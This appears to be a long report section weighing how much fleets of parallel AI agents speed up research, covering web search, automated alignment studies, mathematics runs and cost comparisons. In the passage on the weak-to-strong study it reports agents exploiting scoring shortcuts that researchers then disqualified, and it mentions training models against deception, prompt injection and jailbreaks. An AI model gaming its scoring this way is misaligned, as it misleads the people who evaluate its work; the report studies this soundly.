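Web search is the task where agents most clearly benefit from working in parallel, and a single agent can get some of that benefit without a team. In *W&D*, a study by the software company Salesforce, Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) had one agent make several searches or page requests in the same step. Because the agent reads all the results itself, no information is lost in messages between agents. On 100 hard search questions, GPT-5 answered 68 correctly with three requests per step, taking an average of 904 seconds. With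 one request per step, it answered 66 correctly, took an average of 1,523 seconds and cost one and a half times as much. Tripling the requests per step therefore made it 1.7 times as fast. If speedup followed a power law in the number of requests per step, the exponent would be 0.47, close to the 0.44 for the block-pushing robots.

The best number of requests per step depended on how many steps the agent had. With 10 steps, eight requests per step did best, giving 56 correct answers compared with 44 for one request. With 100 steps, eight requests per step gave 63 correct answers and three gave 68. Starting with three requests per step and tapering to one did about 6% better than a constant three, presumably because early searches explore and later ones depend on what the earlier ones found.

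Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a centralized team in a commercial product. A lead agent plans the search and starts several subagents, each with its own history. The subagents search at the same time and send back condensed findings. On Anthropic's internal test, this team beat a single agent by 90.2%. Asked to name all the board members of the S&P 500's information technology companies, the team divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed. Starting three to five subagents at once, each making several requests in parallel, cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

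However, by Anthropic's count, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team uses about 15 times as many as a chat, so the team had nearly four times the single agent's budget. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a similar public test. When Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal budgets, the teams did at most 9% better on web research. Their tests and Anthropic's used different questions and models, but much of Anthropic's 90% gain probably came from using more tokens, which a team can do quickly. Using more tokens to save time can still be reasonable for someone who has cheap tokens.

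Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system also wasted effort. The lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, and subagents distracted one another with updates. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage," one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others investigated the same topic, supply chains in 2025. More detailed instructions reduced the problem.

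The lead agent also had to wait for its slowest subagent before starting the next round, and it could not redirect the others while it waited. These delays become more common as the fleet grows. If each subagent has a 2% chance of getting stuck in a round, about one round in 10 is late with five subagents, and almost every round is late with 300. A larger fleet would need a lead agent that acts on results as they arrive. Anthropic expected this to make errors and conflicting results harder to manage.

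In June 2025, Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on in parallel than searches do, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with one another in real time. Changes to the same program often interfere with one another, which searches rarely do. This matters for AI research because much of it consists of writing and changing code. Newer models may coordinate better.

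### Problems that hundreds of agents can share

Hundreds of agents can work on a problem at once if each can do its part without waiting for the others, the results are short, and a test can check them. For example, a research group might want to know whether a new training method beats the usual one across 300 combinations of model size and dataset. Each agent sets up and runs one comparison and reports two numbers, which a program collects in a table. The agents don't need to communicate, and a faulty comparison affects only one of the 300 entries. The group will probably run short of chips for the training runs long before coordination becomes a problem.

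Finding out why a large training run becomes unstable after three weeks is a different problem, because each test rules out some causes and determines which test makes sense next. Whoever chooses that test needs to know all the earlier results in detail. Three hundred agents could list possible causes within an hour and try many of them on small copies of the model. But if the fault appears only at full size, the remaining tests must run one after another on the same chips, and a team of three or four agents would finish almost as soon as the fleet.

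A modest fleet can split into small teams that work on separate questions. If 300 agents form 60 teams of five and everyone within a team talks to everyone else, there are 600 links, compared with 44,850 if all 300 agents talk to one another. The peaks at five, seven and 16 agents are then limits on how many agents to put on one question, and the fleet can grow as long as the actor has more independent questions. A small research group may not have 60 such questions worth asking, and someone still has to read 60 sets of answers.

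## Small fleets compared with human researchers

Nearly all the experiments so far compare agents with other agents, so they can't show whether a small fleet does better than good researchers on the same problem. Three studies from 2026 come closer to answering this. In two of them, researchers at Anthropic compared teams of nine and five agents with people on scored problems, and the agents did better. In the third, a group led from Princeton University gave agents two open-ended research questions, and the agents failed at both.

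### A weak teacher and a strong student

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, worry that people will eventually have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports on a small version of this problem, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The teacher was an openly released model with half a billion parameters, and the student had about four billion. The models had to predict which of two replies to a chat message people would prefer. The student learned from examples that the teacher had labeled, often wrongly. A student that simply copies its teacher also copies the mistakes, so researchers look for training methods that let the student use its own knowledge to avoid them.

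Wen and colleagues score a method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a score on test questions, and the ceiling is the same student's score after training on the correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's wrong labels did no harm. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.23 is right 64.6% of the time, and one with a PGR of 0.97 is right 79.4%.

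Two members of the research team spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, posted its findings to a shared forum, exchanged code with the others, and could submit solutions for scoring without limit.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about 89 hours each, and cost about $18,000 in tokens and training runs, or $22 per agent-hour. At that rate, 300 agents running continuously for a year would cost about $58 million. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112 hours. Their time would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its later study. The agents cost about as much as the people but made much more progress.

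### How fair the contest was

The agents started with working code for the methods that the two people had tuned, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the agents' work as "five further days" of research. In effect, the people did the first seven days of a project and the agents did the next five. Nobody knows how far the two people would have got in five more days, so the study gives no speedup in time to a fixed result.

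The people also had a narrower job. They tuned known methods to provide a reference point, while the agents could invent and combine methods and had about seven times as many hours. The researchers had expected several of the agents' successful directions to fail. A group of nine people with the same freedom and the same 800 hours would surely have beaten 0.23, but the study doesn't show by how much.

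The problem suited agents well because each training run took less than two hours, which gave every agent time to learn from dozens of runs in a row, and because Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success. Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents could in principle "compress months of human research into hours". That seems doubtful even for this problem, because a few hours allow only a few training runs in a row.

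### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The agents could submit as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 probably comes from tuning their methods to the test questions. They also found scoring shortcuts that none of the researchers had foreseen, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught using them. A better test of the agents' work is to apply it to data they had not optimized against.

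Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on two new tasks, judging answers to math problems and judging computer programs. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The code result was still twice that of the best human-tuned method. The other method reached 0.75 on math but made the student model worse on code. It relied on the student's knowledge from before training, which was much more limited for code.

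The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which replies people found more helpful. The score improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes it as one of the best and gives it a PGR of 0.78. This was the only trial in the study that resembles what an AI company needs, but it tested only one method and one simple way of asking the model for its opinion, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they set it up badly. They conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were working with.

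### How the agents crowded into a few ideas

Wen and colleagues also compared the team that reached 0.97 with a team of nine agents that had no directions. Each agent in the directed team had a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that look inside the model or giving some training examples more weight than others. The undirected team progressed more slowly and ended with almost three times the human score, or somewhat below 0.69.

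The researchers traced the difference to a loss of variety. They had Claude assign every idea to one of 11 families of methods, such as self-training, in which the student learns from its own predictions, or data filtering, which discards doubtful examples. At each step they calculated the entropy of the agents' choices:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of agents working on the first family, p₂ the share working on the second, and so on. If all nine agents work on the same family, H is 0 bits. If each works on a different one, H is 3.2 bits. If five work on self-training, two on data filtering and two on a third family, H is 1.4 bits, the same as for about 2.7 equally popular families (2^H). H fell quickly for the undirected agents as they gathered around a few directions, mainly self-training, while the directed agents stayed spread out.

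More detailed guidance backfired. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many of the ideas sounded sensible but did not work. A fixed order of steps also hurt, because it led agents to start full-sized training runs before they had tested the premise in small experiments. These observations come from trial runs during development, not a controlled comparison.

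The main comparison has only one team on each side, so luck may explain some of the gap. Anthropic's later study, which also gave agents different starting points, found no lasting benefit. In that study, 21 teams of five agents tried to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Seven teams got no human ideas, seven got one human idea shared by all five agents, and seven got five different human ideas. The teams with five ideas started with more variety than those with one (1.9 bits of entropy against 1.5), but the advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts. In the second half of the runs, all the teams had an entropy near 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the differences were within the noise.

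Low entropy can have a good cause. Agents that try six approaches and settle on the one that works lose variety, but their later attempts in the same family may be the most useful ones. In the April study, the undirected agents seem to have settled too soon. In the jailbreak test, every team could read a survey of the research literature before it began, so even the unguided teams had a sensible starting point. Both studies measured variety within teams that share their results. The five ideas merged within 20 attempts, or about four per agent, which suggests that a fleet of 300 would have to keep its groups apart for a while to preserve their different directions.

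### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

The later study had more agents, more problems and far more people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small, openly released models. These included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion), deception (stating something the model knows to be false) and revealing personal information. The study first appeared in August 2026 with a title that made a stronger claim, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

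For each failure, four agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. Then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one H200 chip and received a score. It then started a fresh session, keeping only a file of notes on what it had tried. Each team tested about 150 methods.

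The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closes, averaged over three to five tests with a geometric mean. A geometric mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so a method that closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores 0, while one that closes 40% on all three scores 40%. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

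Twenty-eight researchers wrote 30 proposals for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each proposal. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the failures. The research team then programmed the proposals, trained a model with each one three times and scored the results. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human proposal both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to get ahead.

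Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted one design and could not see its results or correct it, while the agents improved theirs about 150 times. Training methods rarely work as first written, and under the harsh scoring rule, overlooking one test results in a score of zero. The human researchers may also not have been the strongest in the field.

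The agents' result also benefits from picking the best of many attempts. By the earlier formula for independent runs, the best of 150 attempts is expected to lie 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four, roughly the number of human proposals per failure, only 1.0. The agents' best idea would therefore score well above the humans' best even if their typical idea were no better. Part of this advantage is real, since testing more methods finds better ones, and part is luck in noisy scoring, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

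On deception, the proposals of six researchers closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents averaged 85% over several runs. However, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both use the same core idea of training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. One researcher came up with this idea in a day, without running the training.

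The agents' lead is small when measured as time to a fixed result. The people took up to eight hours to write their proposals, and where there was a human result to beat, five agents needed 8.6 hours to beat the best one. The agents kept improving after that, while the people had stopped working. The difference in cost is much larger. At $150 an hour, four proposals cost up to $4,800, while 43 agent-hours cost about $170 at the study's estimate of $4 each, plus the hire of five chips for a day. Chen and colleagues read the result as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the tests, agents finding promising methods and people refining them.

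Thirty agent teams that started from a human proposal did about as well as 30 that started from their own ideas. This is evidence that agents can find good starting points themselves on problems that researchers have already written a lot about. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one technique from the published literature.

### What 150 attempts added

A modest fleet could make thousands of attempts instead of 150, so it matters how much the later attempts contribute. In the ten main runs, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run.

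Chen and colleagues also checked whether the last gains in score were real. For two failures, they took methods from the bottom, middle and top of the rankings and had an AI judge rate the resulting models in simulated conversations, from 1 (safe) to 10. For deception, the original model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the ranking lowered this to 5.4 and the top method to 5.7, so the top method did no better than the middle one. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a text it is reading, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.5 with the middle method and 2.1 with the top one. The sample is small, and Chen and colleagues offer other explanations, such as a limit on how safe such small models can become. But if the pattern is general, much of what a larger fleet would add to the top score would make little difference in use.

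A narrow score is an even worse target for agents. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and together they trained 453 methods. Each team did well on its own test, but the winning methods barely changed the results on other tests of the same behavior. For a small actor, choosing several good tests at the start may therefore matter more than adding agents. That choice takes human judgment, and it was the only job Chen and colleagues kept for themselves.

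The study's test closest to practical use was more encouraging than the trial with Sonnet 4 in April. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model closed 65% of the gap on the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, the agents had optimized for those conversations, while Anthropic's full training has to address many problems that those conversations do not cover.

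### Two questions without a score

Both Anthropic studies gave agents a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' original authors to review the results. One question was about the personas that a language model can adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model have changed in character. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers weren't public during the runs.

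For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own tokens, additional money for chips, and open internet access. It could hand work to subagents and ask an AI reviewer to assess its drafts. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify and the writing hard to follow, and one objected that a few failed attempts did not show that no method could work. But they praised the literature reviews and said the agents' initial ideas resembled their own early approaches.

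The agents handled the practical work almost without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty rented machines and checked their statistics. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. However, the agents lacked judgment about when to persist. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other rejected six approaches after small tests in its first 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the problem had no solution of the kind it had looked for. The AI reviewer that the agents could consult never accepted a draft, but they added qualifications instead of trying something else.

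Both agents finished with more than half of their token budget unspent, though they could see how much was left and had been told to use it. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that more time or money would have produced longer papers with the same faults. They repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a setup that coordinates several agents, and the money ran out after just over two days. The agents had spent most of it testing ideas and had little left for a larger experiment or for writing. The paper had most of the same weaknesses, although this run used real data where the earlier one had mostly used artificial data.

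### What the failures imply about adding agents

If a single agent stops with half its budget left, giving it more of the same resources won't help. A fleet could instead attempt the same question many times and rely on a few rare successes. If one run in 50 produced a good paper, 300 runs would yield about six.

Someone would still have to find those six. An expert reading one paper a day would need 300 days, and the AI reviewers are not yet a substitute. They rejected both papers, as the human experts did, but neither was good, so the study cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts that the experts' later verdicts suggest were poor. The runs also failed in similar ways, and AISI warns that shared training may make AI agents' outputs more alike than people's. If all 300 agents give up on good ideas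 too early, the chance of a good paper may be much lower than one in 50.

A fleet might do better by dividing the question. Instead of one agent rejecting six approaches in 14 hours, six agents could each have spent the full six days on one approach, with a seventh comparing the results. This resembles the vague starting points that helped in the April study. It would address the habit of giving up early but not the poor choice of data, and Kirgis and colleagues did not test it.

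The study's evidence is thin, as its authors acknowledge. It tested only two questions, and an agent that succeeded at one such question in three would still fail both 44% of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches, which may have made them less open to a different one. The task required a paper, so an agent with nothing to report had no way to say so. A software fault also wiped the agent's session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, although the paper from the run with fewer interruptions was not clearly better.

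A more basic limit is that no human team tried to answer these questions in six days. The original authors took months and used far more computing power. The agents fell well short of a good conference paper, but a strong human team might also have failed in the same time. The study therefore doesn't measure a speedup, and it does not rule out that a person working with a few dozen agents would have finished sooner than the original authors.

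The researchers' own views may matter here too. In the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), two members of the team say they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, and the paper explains that they doubt it will soon run out of control. They expect agents to speed up work that has a clear score, such as making existing systems more efficient, without causing rapid progress across the board. By Amdahl's law, if half of a project is open-ended and agents make the other half 100 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.98 times as fast. The dispute is therefore largely about how much AI progress comes from scored problems. Someone who thinks nearly all of it does can accept the two rejections and still expect a modest fleet to be very useful.

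### Agents, people and extra time

The finding that agents do well at first and people catch up predates these studies. METR's RE-Bench compared agents with human experts on seven machine learning engineering problems under the same time limits. The agents led when given two hours, but people gained more from extra time. Those agents ran on models that are now about two years old, and agents have since become much better at using longer periods. In METR's 2026 estimates for the NanoGPT contest, people similarly overtake agents, but only at budgets of a few thousand dollars.

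Newer results show large gains over the first hours. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), where agents write training tasks for other models, the open model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with three hours. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro did steadily better on scored machine-learning problems as its time budget grew. It also paced its work differently when it was given a longer time limit.

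Gains are weaker over longer periods. Chen and colleagues ran two teams of 12 agents for a week, giving each agent eight H100 chips. The task was to make a larger model safer in ten ways at once. The score, from 0 to 100, rises with the number of behaviors improved and the size of the improvements.

| Model that the agents trained | After 2 hours | After 1 day | After 3 days | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
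| GLM-4, 32 billion parameters | 11.2 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 4.2 | 20.2 | 38.7 | 38.7 |

On GLM-4, the agents had reached half of their final score after two hours. On Qwen2.5, they found their best method with 80 hours left, and the next 112 attempts did not improve on it. Higher scores were possible, but almost always with models that refused harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and a check rejected those models.

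On open scientific problems, longer runs did not go with better results. *Into the Unknown* (2026) compares 135 papers that nine agents wrote on 15 research topics. The two slowest agents, which ran on the open models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, typically took 19.5 and 13.9 hours and were among those that met the fewest of the graders' criteria. These agents may have been weaker to begin with, so this does not show that the extra hours did harm. But it suggests that a small actor using open models can't count on longer runs to make up for a weaker model.

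These results cover only agents, so we don't know how much people would have gained from the same hours. Repeating METR's design with current models would show this if people and small fleets started from the same code and both could run experiments for a day, a week and a month.

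## Reports of runs with dozens to thousands of agents

Controlled experiments on research problems have used fewer than ten agents. Evidence about larger fleets comes from single runs, usually described by people who organized the run or work for the company that sells the model.

### One engineer and 64 agents

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the translation took 11 days and estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year to translate the 535,496 lines of code. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he did much of the work with a pre-release version of its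 model Claude Fable 5, so he has an interest in reporting a success.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are programmed loops that start agents and pass work between them. In the translation loop, one agent rewrote a file, two others looked for reasons the new version was wrong, and a further step applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it. Sumner tried the loop on three files before starting it on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, agents that shared one copy of the code began to undo one another's work. Giving every agent its own copy would have filled his disk, so he banned the commands that did the damage. When the work then went too slowly, he split it among four groups of 16 agents and gave each group its own copy.

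At their fastest the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked at first. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the code took about two days, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went into getting Bun's commands to run, passing its tests and cleaning up the code. More agents at the writing stage could therefore have saved at most two of the project's 11 days. Sumner spent most of the project reading the agents' output and changing the loops when he saw a mistake recur.

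The agents had an unusually good way to check their work. Bun's existing tests make about a million checks, and they work on either version because Sumner's team wrote them in a third language. The port was therefore a scored engineering problem, since the old program already defined every right answer. The new version is in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on Bun. Eleven days instead of a year is a speedup of 33, but the year is Sumner's estimate and the only baseline, and he did not repeat the port with eight agents.

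### Sixty to a hundred agents on one problem

A fleet of about the same size produced a mathematical result that specialists had not reached. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which claims that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of those points. The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven share to more than 66%. It generated over 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 subagents and wrote some 31 million tokens of mathematics.

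This result was checked more thoroughly than most of its kind. Mathematicians read and condensed the argument, a version in Lean (software that checks every logical step of a proof) confirmed it, and a later proof by a different method reached the same figures. The account includes no report of an attempt with six subagents or with none, and no count of how many of the 600 ideas mattered.

Autoscience, a startup that sells automated machine-learning research, makes the most direct claim about the number of agents. Its chief executive, Eliot Cowan, told R&D World that the company has 100 systems work independently on one goal and keeps the best result, and that this gives meaningfully better outcomes than a single attempt. He made the claim as the company announced $14 million in new funding, and he gave no figures. The best-of-N calculation predicts such a gain for any process whose results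 vary, so the useful number would be how far the best of 100 beat the best of 10. Autoscience did win a silver medal in a Kaggle contest with 3,300 teams, but R&D World did not report how many systems worked on the entry.

### 936 agents in human-run laboratories

A late-2026 preprint describes a fleet near the upper end of the modest range. More than 40 co-authors from MIT, Stanford and other institutions followed 936 agents in human-operated laboratories for 12 weeks. Times Higher Education reports that people chose broad themes, such as how to train language models further after their initial training, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. Each agent typically led one study from literature review to publication, and agents exchanged criticism and code in 229 chat rooms they set up themselves. They published 936 studies. The agents may not all have run at the same time.

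The co-authors compared the studies with recent preprints by people, without telling the raters which were which. The agents' studies scored higher on experimental rigor, clarity, detail for reproducing the work, and how well the claims matched the evidence. The human papers scored higher on novelty and significance. A new method, concept or problem setting appeared in 89% of the human papers and 20% of the agents' studies. At those rates, about 187 of the 936 studies would contain something new, the same number as in about 210 human papers.

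The rigor ratings deserve some suspicion because language models assigned at least some of them from the text of the papers alone. The co-authors found that under this kind of evaluation, agents often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in their experimental code. In the last week, one laboratory started a journal that ran the submitted code, which caught flaws that AI reviewers had missed in the text. Agents often retracted mistaken claims in public, but talking to other agents did not by itself make their work rigorous.

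Without human direction, the agents concentrated on small open models and slight variations on existing benchmarks. Single agents have shown the same weakness. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a single agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers, which AI reviewers also rated low for novelty. Two earlier single-agent papers fared no better with the human experts whom Kirgis and colleagues asked. The 936-agent study had no comparison group of 90 agents, so it can't show whether ten times as many agents produced more novel work, in total or per agent. It does suggest that hundreds of agents given only a theme mostly produce competent variations on existing work.

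### Thousands of agents on mouse brain cells

OpenAI, working with the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research, used thousands of agents on data from millions of mouse brain cells in which researchers had disrupted different genes. Each agent took one genetic change, studied how the cells responded and searched the literature for an explanation. A further step combined the answers into one map. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reports that the run took 32 minutes, and that the team estimated people would need months to a year to go through the changes one by one.

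This is one of the few large runs with any comparison. Given the largest workload, a single agent cited 11 references and the many agents cited more than 700. In blind comparisons, experts preferred the many agents' reports 75% of the time. But one agent given the whole dataset is a weak baseline, since it must fit thousands of genes into a single context. If the same agent had worked through the genes in turn, with a fresh context each time, it would presumably have written much the same reports over some weeks.

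There is no comparison with a modest fleet. If the run used 3,000 agents, 300 could do the same work in ten shifts, taking a little over five hours instead of 32 minutes. Few research projects would be affected by the difference, because the work that follows takes much longer. Scientists still have to test the run's leads in the laboratory, including a possible link between cholesterol regulation and a gene involved in a rare disease that resembles Parkinson's.

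### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the Millennium Prize Problem of whether, under these equations, a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the proof came from about 10,000 agents running at once on an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The agents worked for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion output tokens, roughly 4,000 times as many as the model wrote in the Riemann run. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

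The work happened in stages, which the figure of 10,000 agents does not show. OpenAI had set groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and on some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, a version of the question for fluids without viscosity (the Euler equations), in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to start from. If the Euler agents began when the whole effort did, more than half of the 88 hours had passed before they finished the step that the rest of the work depended on.

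Those 100 agents put in about 5,000 agent-hours. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would put in 880,000, which is an upper limit because OpenAI added agents along the way. A fleet of 300 would need four months to match that. It is unknown whether a fleet of that size would also find the proof in four months, since it would explore fewer approaches at once but could learn more from each before starting the next. The smaller fleet would not save much money. OpenAI executives put the cost of the run in the "millions of dollars" on a call with reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate of several million to ten million dollars at list prices, with a guess of about one million for OpenAI's own computing costs.

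Partway through the run, OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version of the model. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. OpenAI gives no results for a smaller group, for the older version of the model, or for groups that didn't receive ideas from the others.

The proof has passed some checks. The Clay Institute stated on September 11 that the problem "has apparently been settled", and left the question of credit to a slow formal process. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) explains that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem is probably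 true, but few people, if any, yet understand why, and mathematicians were still working through the argument two months after the announcement.

### What $220,000 bought on Erdős problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures chosen from the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All 68 were open in August 2026, and each would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved it. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours of working time, and had to deliver a proof or disproof that passed a Lean check. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none.

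Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then made further attempts with Astra, usually with more money for each. Over all attempts Astra solved five of the 68, at a total cost of over $220,000:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
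| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Within its spending limits, the official run cost about $20,000, so spending 11 times as much produced 2.5 times as many solutions. If solutions grew as a power of spending, the exponent would be 0.38. But Epoch AI's software charged Astra at the prices of a cheaper model, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost between $545 and $572. With that overspending included, the official run cost about $37,000 and solved three problems. The third was problem 1, solved at $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the score. The exponent is then 0.29, and one more lucky attempt would change it again.

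There are bigger reasons not to read these numbers as returns to adding agents. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that the later attempts differed from the official ones in budget, in how Epoch AI set up the agent and in the number of tries per problem. Every success on problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so longer attempts may have mattered more than repeated ones. Some attempts on each of these problems failed, so luck also played a part. Each agent could also start subagents. Finally, a failure may mean only that the agent found an argument but could not write it in Lean.

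Repeated attempts on one problem show more clearly what independent runs add, because the hours were recorded. If the six agents that solved problem 74 had started together and stopped at the first proof, they would have finished in five hours, compared with an average of 11 hours for one agent. That speedup of 2.2 corresponds to a λ of 0.43, at about 2.7 times the cost. On problem 126, four agents would have taken eight hours instead of 12.5, which gives a λ of 0.32. Both values are similar to those from the robot experiments, but they come from tiny samples with mixed set-ups. The gain must also level off as agents are added, because no agent can write and check a long proof in minutes.

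The copies also varied in their arguments. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six solutions of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments and the four solutions of problem 126 also contain three. The two disproofs of problem 1 seem to be the same.

Astra made too few attempts at the problems it didn't solve to show whether more runs would solve them. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of these problems, two to five on each, and all failed. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, 172 failures in a row would still happen 18% of the time, and a modest fleet making 300 runs at one problem would very probably solve it. It's equally possible that Astra has no chance at all on most of these problems, in which case 300,000 runs would fail too.

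Meanwhile, others have solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running list of solutions, shows 17 of the 68 solved by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Those proofs probably come from the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes result, which OpenAI had already credited with more than 100 other solutions. If so, a better model solved more of the problems in two months than Epoch AI did by spending $200,000 on extra attempts with the older one, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents or tokens OpenAI used on each problem.

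### Failures that nobody announces

Epoch AI published the failures from the Erdős runs, which is unusual. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not." If 100 groups each ran a large fleet on a famous problem and each had a 5% chance of success, the public would read about five successes and conclude that large fleets solve famous problems. OpenAI's announcement gives partial information about unsuccessful attempts. Its agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they attempted, so some 170 billion went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and from those OpenAI announced one solution, for Euler. That result understates the agents' chances, because OpenAI took them off the other Millennium problems before they had finished.

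OpenAI also had an advantage in choosing its target. It began its effort after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later traced the rumor to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had in fact solved a related problem about Euler's equations with an outside force. A small actor choosing among a hundred open questions usually has no such hint about which one can be solved.

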